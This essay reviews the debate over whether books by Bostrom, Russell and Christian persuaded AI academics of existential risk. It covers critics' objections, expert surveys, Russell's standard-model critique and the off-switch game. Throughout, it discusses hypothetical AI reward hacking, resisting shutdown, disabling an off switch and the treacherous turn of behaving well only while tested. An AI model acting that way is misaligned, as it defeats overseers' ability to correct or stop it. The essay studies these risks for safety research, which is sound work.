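# Did Human Compatible, The Alignment Problem and similar books persuade academics that AI is risky?

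## How AI risk was first argued, and why many academics dismissed it

Since the mid-2010s, several widely read books have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do enormous harm, up to ending humanity, by pursuing something other than what people want. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued this from thought experiments and general claims about highly intelligent agents (the philosophical framing). *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *The Alignment Problem* (2020), by the science writer Brian Christian, argue from current machine learning methods and their known failures, such as biased classifiers and game-playing agents that exploit a loophole in the scoring (the technical framing). Many academics had dismissed Bostrom's case, and it is unclear whether the later books persuaded them.

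It is hard to tell whether these books persuaded academics, because few academics have said publicly how a book changed their thinking. AI also progressed rapidly in the same years, which could have changed minds on its own. Surveys of researchers, such as the AI Impacts surveys of conference authors that began in 2016, mostly record what people think and seldom why they came to think it.

Suppose a cleaning robot learns by trial and error and gets one point for every gram of dirt it sucks up. The rule that assigns the points is the reward function, and training pushes the robot to score as high as possible. The owner wants a clean floor, but the reward function counts only dirt collected. This is reward misspecification, where the objective omits or distorts something the designers care about. The robot may then learn to tip out its bin and suck up the same dirt again, because this scores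 more points than cleaning the next room. Researchers call that reward hacking, getting a high score in a way the designers did not want. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want it to pursue, which here is a clean floor.

If the robot vacuum were much better at planning, a plan that keeps its owner away from the switch would score higher than one that doesn't, because the robot collects no more dirt once it is switched off. This is true even though nobody wrote survival into the reward. Staying switched on has become an instrumental goal, something an agent seeks because it helps with almost any other goal. The legal academic John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), quotes Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers human extinction and any other event that would permanently and drastically destroy the potential for a good future. A robot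 vacuum poses no such risk, and much of the dispute has been about whether failures like the robot's have any connection to existential risk.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Two of the book's main premises come from an earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). The paper defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have that skill to a superhuman degree and use it only to calculate the decimals of pi. Bostrom argued that even if there are moral facts which move any fully rational agent, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. This was his answer to the objection that a truly intelligent being would see what is morally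 right and act on it. The thesis is about what is possible, and Bostrom added in a footnote that it does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine any particular goal.

The second premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims help with so many goals. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The machine that calculates pi, for example, has a reason to acquire computers and energy without limit, and to remove anyone who might interfere. Giving a machine a modest goal does not obviously prevent this. A machine whose only task is to make 32 paperclips could keep spending resources on checking that it had really made 32, as long as no other action had a better expected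 result.

*Superintelligence* adds that AI could improve quickly. If people can build a machine that designs machines better than they do, that machine might design a better one still, and so on, in a process called an intelligence explosion. The first system to go through this process could gain a decisive advantage over everybody else. As Danaher sets out the argument, the first superintelligence may have the power to shape the future, its goals could easily be nothing like human goals, and it would probably have reason to gather resources. People are made of atoms it could use, and they depend on many other resources nearby. The machine could therefore have both the power and a reason to act in ways that lead to human extinction.

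Bostrom argued that engineers could not rely on their usual method of testing a design and fixing its failures, because a capable enough system with bad goals would behave well during testing so that it would be released. He called its later change in behaviour the treacherous turn. In the book's example, which appears in the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, developers give an AI the final goal of making the project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by being useful and pleasant and earning money. Once it is clever enough, it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. If it is also strong enough by then, nobody can stop it to correct the misspecified reward.

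In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the philosopher Betz (2017) reconstructed the central thesis as a claim about what is plausible, namely that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. Danaher was uneasy about the treacherous turn. If safe and dangerous machines alike should be expected to behave well in tests, then no amount of good behaviour could rule out the danger, and by the same reasoning a dangerous machine might already exist and be hiding that it is dangerous. Danaher presented this as a drawback of accepting Bostrom's view rather than a refutation of it, but experimental scientists were unlikely to accept that drawback gladly.

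### What AI academics objected to

The book sold well and won praise from Elon Musk and Bill Gates, but AI researchers were much less enthusiastic. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) reported that many prominent researchers found his basic views implausible, or a distraction from nearer-term benefits and moral problems, at a time when AI could barely guide a robot through opening a door. Their objections fall into four groups, though most critics used more than one.

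One objection was that the risk was too distant to work on. The best-known version came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but he saw nothing productive to do about it now. He repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference in March 2016 (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*) and again in 2017, when he added that talk of evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of lost jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of such objections, quotes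 a common reply that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas a great deal of money and talent is already going into more capable AI.

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are researchers with long records in the field. The AAAI sent 193 of them a single question on his behalf, which gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the result that September in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

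Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that the poll was about timing, not about any threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and Etzioni had counted that answer as a lack of concern. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Bostrom had explicitly said his case did not depend on an imminent breakthrough, and that most people do not ignore climate change just because its worst effects are decades away. In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that scientists should judge claims about AI risk on data. Dafoe and Russell have much the stronger argument about the poll, because the only respondents whose answer conflicts with Bostrom's premises are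 the roughly 20 people who said "never".

**Too speculative.** Etzioni had already appealed to data in early 2016, when Bostrom spoke to an audience of mostly computer scientists at the AAAI conference in Phoenix. *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2016) describes the response. Etzioni drew supportive laughter when he remarked that the talk contained no data at all, though he admitted that the problem hardly allowed for any. Tom Dietterich, the association's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiment could test the idea. Moshe Vardi of Rice University said it was as if everyone had responded to the discovery of DNA's structure by immediately turning to ways of abusing it.

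Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher at Duke University, thought the field's history explained much of this dismissal. Early successes in the 1950s had led to extravagant promises. When those promises failed, the field lost funding and respect, and then the cycle repeated. Researchers learned to be careful. Some stopped calling their work AI, and the rest won respect with better algorithms for well-defined problems. To people with that training, talk about the distant future sounded like the hype that had hurt them before. Conitzer also noted that most of his colleagues had dismissed the line of research behind deep learning until it started to work, so their forecasts were poor even over a few years.

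The early arguments came from people outside AI research. In May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam observed in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* that Musk, Gates and Stephen Hawking had all warned about AI but that none of them was an AI researcher. Bostrom was a philosopher, and Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute to promote work on such risks, was a physicist. After the Phoenix talk, Conitzer saw researchers complain on social media that the conference had given Bostrom credibility he did not deserve. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Khatchadourian that the whole matter was really about religion.

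This fairly described who was most vocal about AI risk, but not who believed in it. Within days of Naam's post, the blogger Scott Alexander responded with Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list of established researchers who had publicly discussed extreme risks or the near prospect of machines surpassing people. It included Russell, David McAllester, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most-used textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI that trains systems by reward). McAllester nonetheless wrote that most academics in computer science "dismiss any talk of real success in artificial intelligence". Alexander also quoted Russell as saying that senior people who had never voiced concern in public were privately coming to think the issue very serious. If Russell was right, opinion had begun to shift at least four years before *Human Compatible*, but he named nobody.

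There are numbers from before the book as well. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to suppose that machines able to do most human jobs will exist at some point, and to spread 100% across five possible long-run effects on humanity. The two worst options drew these average probabilities:

| Group | Replies | "On balance bad" | "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" |
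|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 13% | 8% |

The mainstream technical researchers, in the bottom two rows, were clearly less worried than the other two groups. Even so, 8% is surprisingly high for a community that supposedly found the idea absurd. Low response rates weaken the finding, since people who think the topic is nonsense may not have responded. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire a waste of time. Researchers also disagreed about the risk long before Bostrom wrote about it. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists from the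 early 1970s, in which about half of those who answered a question on a machine "takeover" called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

**Some critics said the risk arguments were unconnected to real systems.** Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded iRobot, made this case most fully in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). His example was the Roomba, his former company's robot vacuum, which he considered perhaps the most purposeful robot then in use. It circles over a dirty patch until the sound of dirt in its suction system drops below a threshold, but it cannot tell a person from any other obstacle and has no idea that houses exist. Brooks wrote that deep learning could sort pictures of cats from other pictures, but it gave a machine no intentions and no grasp of what a cat is. He thought that, with great luck, AI might have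 the intentionality of a lizard in thirty years, and he called worrying about deliberately evil AI "pure fear mongering". Ng likewise said that he saw no realistic path from the software he worked on to software that turns evil. Etzioni, in the passage Naam quoted, said that the popular fear confuses intelligence with autonomy.

Much of this criticism does not address Bostrom's argument. Brooks and Ng denied that machines would become conscious or malicious, but his argument requires neither. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), a reply to critics published by the World Economic Forum, explained that the worry is that AI would wipe people out as a side effect. Brooks later also dismissed concerns that did not depend on malice. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), he complained of hysteria about the field, and Boing Boing's *Distinguished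 scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) includes a passage in which he lists AI "that has values different from ours" and might try to destroy us among the things that will not happen.

Michael Littman, a reinforcement learning researcher, had a better objection, one that doesn't depend on robots being stupid or the danger being centuries away. In a 2015 interview quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, he said that designing safeguards for a general AI nobody understands yet is like trying to engineer airbags before anyone has thought of cars. To answer this objection, someone would have to show that the problem already exists in machines people know how to build, which is where Russell's book starts.

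### Four degrees of being won over

"Won over" can mean several things, and claims about these books often slide from one to another. An academic may:

1. take the question seriously, which means answering the arguments on their merits instead of laughing at them;
2. agree that the problem is real;
3. rank it among the most important problems;
4. change their own work because of it.

People do not always pass through these degrees of persuasion in order. Conitzer accepted a grant from the Future of Life Institute, out of money that Musk had given after *Superintelligence* appeared, and used it to study how machines could make ethical decisions. His work had therefore changed, at least in part, but he wrote in the same article that AI researchers did not know how to address superintelligence usefully, and he never said that he accepted Bostrom's argument. Ng allowed that some AI might turn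 evil in hundreds or thousands of years but saw no reason to do anything about it. The highly cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%, which goes some way towards the second degree but doesn't show whether any of them had reached the fourth. A book could therefore make a subject respectable across a department without leading anyone there to change research topic, and its admirers and critics could both claim to be right about its influence.

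### The books

- **July 2014:** Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. The main statement of the philosophical framing, and the point of comparison for the others.
- **October 2019:** Stuart Russell, *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.
- **2020:** Brian Christian, *The Alignment Problem*.
- **September 2025:** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A later and much starker book about superhuman AI, which also draws on how little researchers can see of what goes on inside modern neural networks.

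## The argument of Human Compatible

Stuart Russell wrote *Human Compatible* for a general audience, but he says in it that he also hopes to convince AI specialists to rethink their basic assumptions. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, released in October 2019 as the book came out, he said that his objective was "to reorient the field of AI". Few people were better placed to try, since he and Peter Norvig wrote the leading AI textbook. Its first edition, in the mid-1990s, had a section on what would happen if the field succeeded, which Russell describes as equivocal. The 2010 edition gave more space to people outside the field who feared losing control of AI. Around 2013, before *Superintelligence* appeared, Russell concluded that AI researchers had been thinking about their subject the wrong way.

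Chapters 1 to 3 of the book cover what intelligence means in people and machines, chapters 4 to 6 cover what could go wrong, and chapters 7 to 10 set out a different way to build AI. According to Rohin Shah's *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book Human Compatible*, Russell thinks his book differs from earlier ones such as *Superintelligence* mainly in explaining how existing AI techniques work and in proposing a technical solution. Shah was then a graduate student at Russell's research centre in Berkeley, though he disagreed with parts of the book.

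### The standard model

Russell mainly criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. The better it does this, the more intelligent it is considered. Russell (2022) gives examples in *If We Succeed*. A route planner looks for the route that minimises a cost function, and a reinforcement learning system is given a reward function. Neighbouring fields share the same assumption, since statisticians minimise a loss function and control engineers minimise a cost function.

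Machine learning researchers choose objectives like these all the time, so Russell can point to mistakes they recognise. In a talk whose slides the Future of Life Institute (2019) put online, he gave the example of image classification. Developers typically train a classifier with a uniform loss, which treats every wrong label as equally bad, so labelling a person as a gorilla counts the same as confusing two breeds of dog. A company whose product makes the first mistake may spend millions on the public relations disaster. The developers know that the two errors are very different, but they don't include this in the objective.

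A review on the Bayesian Investor blog, *Human Compatible* (2020), questions how standard the standard model is. The reviewer writes that hardly anyone defends it against Russell and that people mostly use it as a simple way to think about goals in the abstract. That may be true of what researchers believe, but Russell's argument only requires that they build systems this way, and in 2019 most did.

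Russell calls the danger of misspecified rewards the King Midas problem, after the old story of the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly that, so even his food turned to gold. Russell's field had its own examples. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites one from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a vacuum robot dumps out its dirt so that it can clean it up again.

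Russell's main real-world example is social media. Platforms program their algorithms with the seemingly harmless goal of maximising clicks. Russell argues that the algorithms do this by changing users as well as by showing them things they like. People with extreme views are more predictable, so an algorithm that gradually pushes them towards an extreme can choose items they will almost certainly click on.

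This example is risky for a book meant to convince scientists, because the evidence is mixed. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020) cited studies which found that YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers, though it added that the findings may not apply to YouTube's older algorithm. Russell was more careful in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which says the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation.

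### Why correcting the objective is not enough

If a recommendation system does harm, its owners can in principle retrain it or turn it off. Russell argues that people would lose this option with a sufficiently capable machine. The survival of gorillas depends on the decisions of a more intelligent species. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether people can avoid ending up in the same position with machines.

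In Human Compatible, Russell gives the example of a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It would resist being switched off because, in his best-known line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Bostrom had reached the same conclusion, but Russell derives it from the kind of objective-maximising program that his colleagues already write.

On the podcast, Russell said that resetting a machine and correcting its objective works "when machines are stupid". If a machine with the wrong objective were more intelligent than people, it would be in a kind of chess match with humanity, and humanity would lose. Designers would have to get the objective right the first time, which he considers impossible, partly because people don't fully know their own preferences. Russell has never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he can't tell a machine whether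 he wants it. What people want also depends on circumstances they don't mention. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to go to the airport will want to go somewhere else if the hospital calls to say her child is in the emergency room.

Leaving something out of an objective can be much worse than it sounds. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, explained why in terms that any engineer would recognise. If a system optimises a function of many variables and the objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. Suppose that a system divides 10 units of a resource between x and y. Its designers score it on x alone, but people value x times y:

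| x | y | Score (x) | Value to people (x × y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The system chooses x = 10 and y = 0, which has the highest score but is worth nothing to anybody. An even split would have been worth 25. The table also shows why testing might not reveal the mistake. As a weak system improves from x = 2 to x = 5, the score and the real value rise together, so the designers have good reason to think they chose the right objective. Beyond x = 5, each increase in the score makes people worse off.

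Suppose the designers notice the problem and require y to be at least 3. The system now chooses x = 7 and y = 3, which is worth 21, so the patch helps a lot. But a patch protects only what the designers have thought of. If people also care about some z that uses the same 10 units, and nobody listed it, the system will still set z to zero.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a more general version. In its model, the things people value compete for resources, and the score includes only some of them and always rises when there is more of those. If the optimisation converges, everything the score leaves out ends up at its minimum. This result depends on the score always rising in this way. An Alignment Forum post, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, points out that Russell's claim is less obvious when a system only has to bring some variables to ordinary values.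 If the designers had asked for x = 5, for instance, the system would not have needed to take any more from y. But modest targets might also be unsafe, as Bostrom had argued with his example of the 32 paperclips.

### Russell's proposal

Russell's alternative is to stop giving machines a fixed objective. He proposes three principles for their design:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
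2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The machine learns about people's preferences ultimately from what they do.

What people say is part of their behaviour, so the machine still takes instructions, but it treats them as evidence about what someone wants. If Russell asks for coffee at a desert petrol station 250 miles from the nearest town, and there isn't any, the robot should offer him tea instead of crossing the desert to find some. In the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem*, he says that Midas would have been better off with a robot that asked whether he was sure.

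The proposal also deals with one kind of reward hacking. Alexander's review gives the example of a robot that is rewarded whenever it hears its owner say "thank you". If it were strong enough, it could threaten her until she said it a million times. Russell would have the robot treat thanks as evidence about whether it had done what she wanted. Thanks given under threat wouldn't be evidence of that, so the robot would have no reason to threaten her.

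The mathematics comes from the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, a method Russell helped to invent, which infers the reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning isn't enough by itself, because people who want coffee don't want a robot that wants coffee too, and someone making coffee as efficiently as possible isn't necessarily teaching the robot how to make it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the problem as a game between a human who knows the reward function and a robot that doesn't. Both receive the human's reward. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. Because she benefits when the robot learns, she has a reason to teach it.

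In one example, a human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Without the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that knew nothing about her preferences beforehand would infer that she prefers staples, probably by a wide margin, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses only 0.02, and the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Overall, she gains more than 4 by making a choice that would be slightly irrational if the robot weren't there.

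Finding the best strategies for such games takes an enormous amount of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced it by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. The Bayesian Investor reviewer had a more basic worry. Researchers know how to train a system on examples of correct answers or a measurable reward, but it is unclear how they would give it an objective that depends on concepts like "human" and "preference" before it has learned those concepts. The reviewer found the approach promising but gave it only a 5% or 10% chance of being a good solution.

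It also becomes much harder when there is more than one person. If Harriet is running late for a meeting with Ivan, a machine that serves only Harriet might make Ivan even later. A machine that gives everyone's interests equal weight might leave Harriet to help people in Somalia, who need it more, so nobody would buy such a machine. Russell discusses both problems in the book and does not claim to have solved them.

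### The off-switch game

Russell responds to the coffee problem by arguing that a machine unsure of what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) show this in a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game*. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

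On page 198 of the book, Russell gives the example of an imaginary robot, Robbie, that is deciding whether to book Harriet into an expensive hotel. As far as Robbie can tell, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) reproduces the example with the same figures.

- **Book now.** The average of −40 and +60 is 10, so booking without asking is worth 10.
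- **Ask Harriet.** There is a 60% chance that the value is positive. In that case it averages 30, and she agrees. There is a 40% chance that it is negative, and then she refuses and the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

Asking Harriet first raises Robbie's expected payoff by 8, because her veto removes a 40% chance of a loss that averages 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always makes the right choice for herself, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The robot must also treat her decision as information about whether the action is good for her. If it regards being switched off as a random event, it has nothing to gain from leaving the switch alone.

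The advantage of asking shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. In Neth's second example, the value lies between −10 and +90, so Robbie is 90% sure that Harriet will like the hotel. Booking now is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Neth also considers a Robbie that sometimes mishears Harriet, taking yes for no and no for yes. With these numbers, asking stops being worthwhile once Robbie mishears more than about 1.2% of her answers. In Russell's original example, asking would still be worthwhile with an error rate of 30%.

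Mistakes by the human have the same effect, and sometimes the robot would be right to ignore them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They also work out the trade-off for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

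σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π′ measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's real value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The incentive is large when the robot is very uncertain and she is good at telling good actions from bad ones. It becomes negative when the robot is confident and she is likely to overrule it for no good reason.

### Does the machine stay deferential?

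A robot that keeps learning from people will become less uncertain, and its reason to defer will shrink. Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the machine has learned everything it can about human preferences, it will maximise its best estimate of them, and it will have the same reason to disable its off switch as a standard-model machine with a fixed objective. If Robbie has narrowed the value of the hotel down to between 5 and 15, then by its calculations a refusal from Harriet could only be a mistake. If there is any chance that she will refuse, Robbie does better by booking without asking.

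The best reply is that a machine that has learned what people want doesn't need to be switched off. Shah argues that such a machine should know that people like being happy and don't like being killed, so acting on what it has learned should turn out well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add in a footnote that a machine could know someone's preferences exactly and still benefit from deferring to them, because they might know a fact about the world that the machine doesn't. This is less reassuring if the machine is superintelligent, because it would seldom expect people to know something it didn't.

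Shah's reply works only if the machine's beliefs are correct. Ryan Carey, whose paper Shah also summarises, pointed out that an off switch is a last resort for when everything else has failed. That may include the machine's understanding of people, so the switch shouldn't depend on it. Russell answers in the book that the machine should never give any hypothesis about human preferences a probability of zero. It could start with simple hypotheses and add more complicated ones when the simple ones fit badly.

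Alexander describes an example from the book that shows how difficult this is. A robot has excellent evidence that someone values paperclips at 80 cents, but she values them at 80 cents only on weekends and at 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot has never considered that the day might matter, no amount of evidence will teach it that it does. If it considers every possible pattern, it will learn only what she wanted at one minute in one room. Shah thinks Russell's approach could work in principle but doubts it is computationally feasible. It is also unclear how the approach would handle preferences that change.

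The machine also needs a good model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want. Lee Sedol made losing moves in his Go match against the program AlphaGo, and a machine that assumed he was perfectly rational would conclude that he wanted to lose. Russell responds that people infer each other's preferences well enough by assuming that someone will usually make the right choice when it is obvious. This is sensible, but it falls well short of the guarantee implied by "provably beneficial", his phrase for the machines he hopes to build. But the objection applies only to his solution, so a specialist could reject the last four chapters entirely and still accept that it is dangerous to give a very capable machine a fixed objective.

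### Russell's replies to his colleagues

Chapter 6, "The Not-So-Great Debate", is about researchers who don't think there is a problem. Russell adapted it into a magazine article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, in which he complains that a great deal of effort has gone into "various forms of denial". He thinks some of the arguments barely need an answer, such as the claim that superhuman AI must be harmless because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world.

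Russell gives a fuller answer to Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argues that when to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work. Russell also proposes a better Mars analogy, in which people are already planning to move the human race there without having considered what anyone will breathe. The asteroid example overstates his case, because nobody could calculate when superintelligent AI would arrive the way astronomers can calculate an orbit. But his point about preparation time doesn't depend on knowing the date.

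Some of Russell's colleagues had suggested that superhuman AI was probably impossible, including in a major report by AI100, a long-running study of the field. Russell found it odd for AI researchers to defend AI by saying that it would never reach its goal, and he attributed this to tribalism. In an article for *Scientific American*, he recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. This shows that confident experts can be wrong about what is impossible, though it is not evidence that superintelligence is coming.

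Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people but have gained little from it. Oren Etzioni had compared worries about AI with the fears of the Luddites. Russell pointed out that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky, who all understood computers well, had raised concerns. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusted the safety culture of advanced societies to deal with any serious risk. Russell answered that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong.

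Russell's exchange with Rodney Brooks best shows how the technical framing differs from Bostrom's. Brooks thought that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding that it was causing problems for people. Russell replied that it might understand this perfectly well, but would not act differently if its objective gave those problems no weight. Bostrom had needed a philosophical argument for the orthogonality thesis, but Russell wrote that it is "just a given" for engineers working in the standard model. Reinforcement learning algorithms accept any reward signal, and making a self-driving car a better driver won't cause it to refuse addresses that are divisible by 17.

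The standard model also gives Russell a partial answer to Michael Littman's objection about airbags and cars. Machines with fixed objectives already exist, and researchers can now study how a machine should behave when it is unsure of its objective. The answer is only partial because the models used in this research are so simple. Shah notes, for example, that the off-switch game ends after a single decision. In a longer game, a robot might do better to disable the switch, do nothing harmful and keep watching people until it knew what they wanted.

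Russell writes that there could be reasonable objections to his view but that he has yet to see one. He puts some of the arguments he likes least in a section called "Instantly Regrettable Remarks" and says they all came from well-known AI researchers. Alexander enjoyed this section a great deal, but researchers who had made such remarks may not have. It was an odd way to approach the people whose assumptions Russell wanted to change.

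### Which steps still depend on superintelligence

A machine learning researcher could accept the early steps of Russell's argument from experience: systems maximise the objective they are given, people leave things out of that objective, and a stronger optimiser exploits the omissions more thoroughly. The x and y example requires only arithmetic, and uncertainty about the objective naturally extends the probabilistic methods that AI researchers adopted in the 1980s.

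The later steps require much more. For a wrong objective to threaten humanity, a machine must be able to outplan people across most of the things that matter, act on a very large scale, and work out that people might switch it off and find a way to prevent this. No image classifier or recommendation algorithm in 2019 could do that. The coffee robot is simpler than Bostrom's examples, but it relies on the same premise of instrumental convergence. The argument also assumes, less obviously, that a machine trained on an objective will pursue it. Shah doubted this for systems produced entirely by learning algorithms, which might acquire a different goal.

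Russell's argument assumes less than Bostrom's did. It works without an intelligence explosion or a single machine that gains a decisive advantage over everybody else. Russell considers a sudden explosion especially dangerous because people would have no time to react, but in his argument slower progress would also lead to machines that people couldn't correct. He expected human-level AI to require several conceptual breakthroughs, in areas such as language understanding and the ability to build on earlier knowledge, and in 2022 he still thought it overly optimistic to rely on more data and computing power. He also predicted then that the field would swing back from deep learning towards systems based on logic and probability, which has not happened. His argument assumes that researchers will succeed in building highly capable machines, but it doesn't depend on how they do it. A researcher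 who considered such machines very unlikely in 2019 could agree with everything Russell wrote about gorillas and clicks and still see no existential risk.

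## The Alignment Problem and other books built on documented failures

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, published in October 2020, is almost entirely about real systems that went wrong, whereas much of Russell's book is about machines that nobody has built. A sceptical researcher can therefore look up most of Christian's cases. He mostly leaves readers to decide what the cases imply about larger risks.

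Christian studied computer science and philosophy before becoming a writer. He said in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning* (Polhemus, 2020) that the book came out of four years of research and about a hundred interviews with machine learning researchers. In *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020), Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), called him a longstanding participant and named 16 of its researchers whose work appears in the book.

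Christian explained his plan for the book in *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (2021), a podcast interview that Wiblin and Harris published for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. When he began in 2016, Bostrom had warned about distant risks, and the mathematician Cathy O'Neil had warned in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) about algorithms that were already treating people unfairly. Christian suspected that the researchers working on these two worries shared the problem of getting machine learning systems to do what people want. About half of the people he told this idea to agreed. Some interviewees told him off the record that they didn't expect the research to lead anywhere, and some of those later changed their minds.

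He also noticed the mood changing at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference. In 2016, people who said they worked on safety got puzzled looks, and a year later the conference had a day-long workshop on it. The book can't have caused any of this, because he hadn't finished writing it yet.

### Prophecy, Agency and Normativity

The book *The Alignment Problem* has three parts of three chapters each, which Declan Grabb outlines in a 2024 review, also titled *The Alignment Problem*, in a journal of forensic psychiatry. Prophecy is about systems that make predictions, with chapters on representation, fairness and transparency. Agency is about reinforcement learning, with chapters on reinforcement, shaping and curiosity. Normativity is about getting human values into machines through imitation, inference and uncertainty.

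"Prophecy", the first part of The Alignment Problem, has the cases newspaper readers are most likely to know, such as the photo software that labelled people as gorillas and the facial recognition systems that did badly on minorities. Christian also explains how researchers tried to remove gender stereotypes from a system that had learned word meanings from a mass of text. According to a review on the Bayesian Investor blog, the corrected system treated "grandmothered in" and "grandfathered in" as equally natural, and the researchers had trouble deciding whether "rabbi" should have a gender, since the answer depends on the branch of Judaism.

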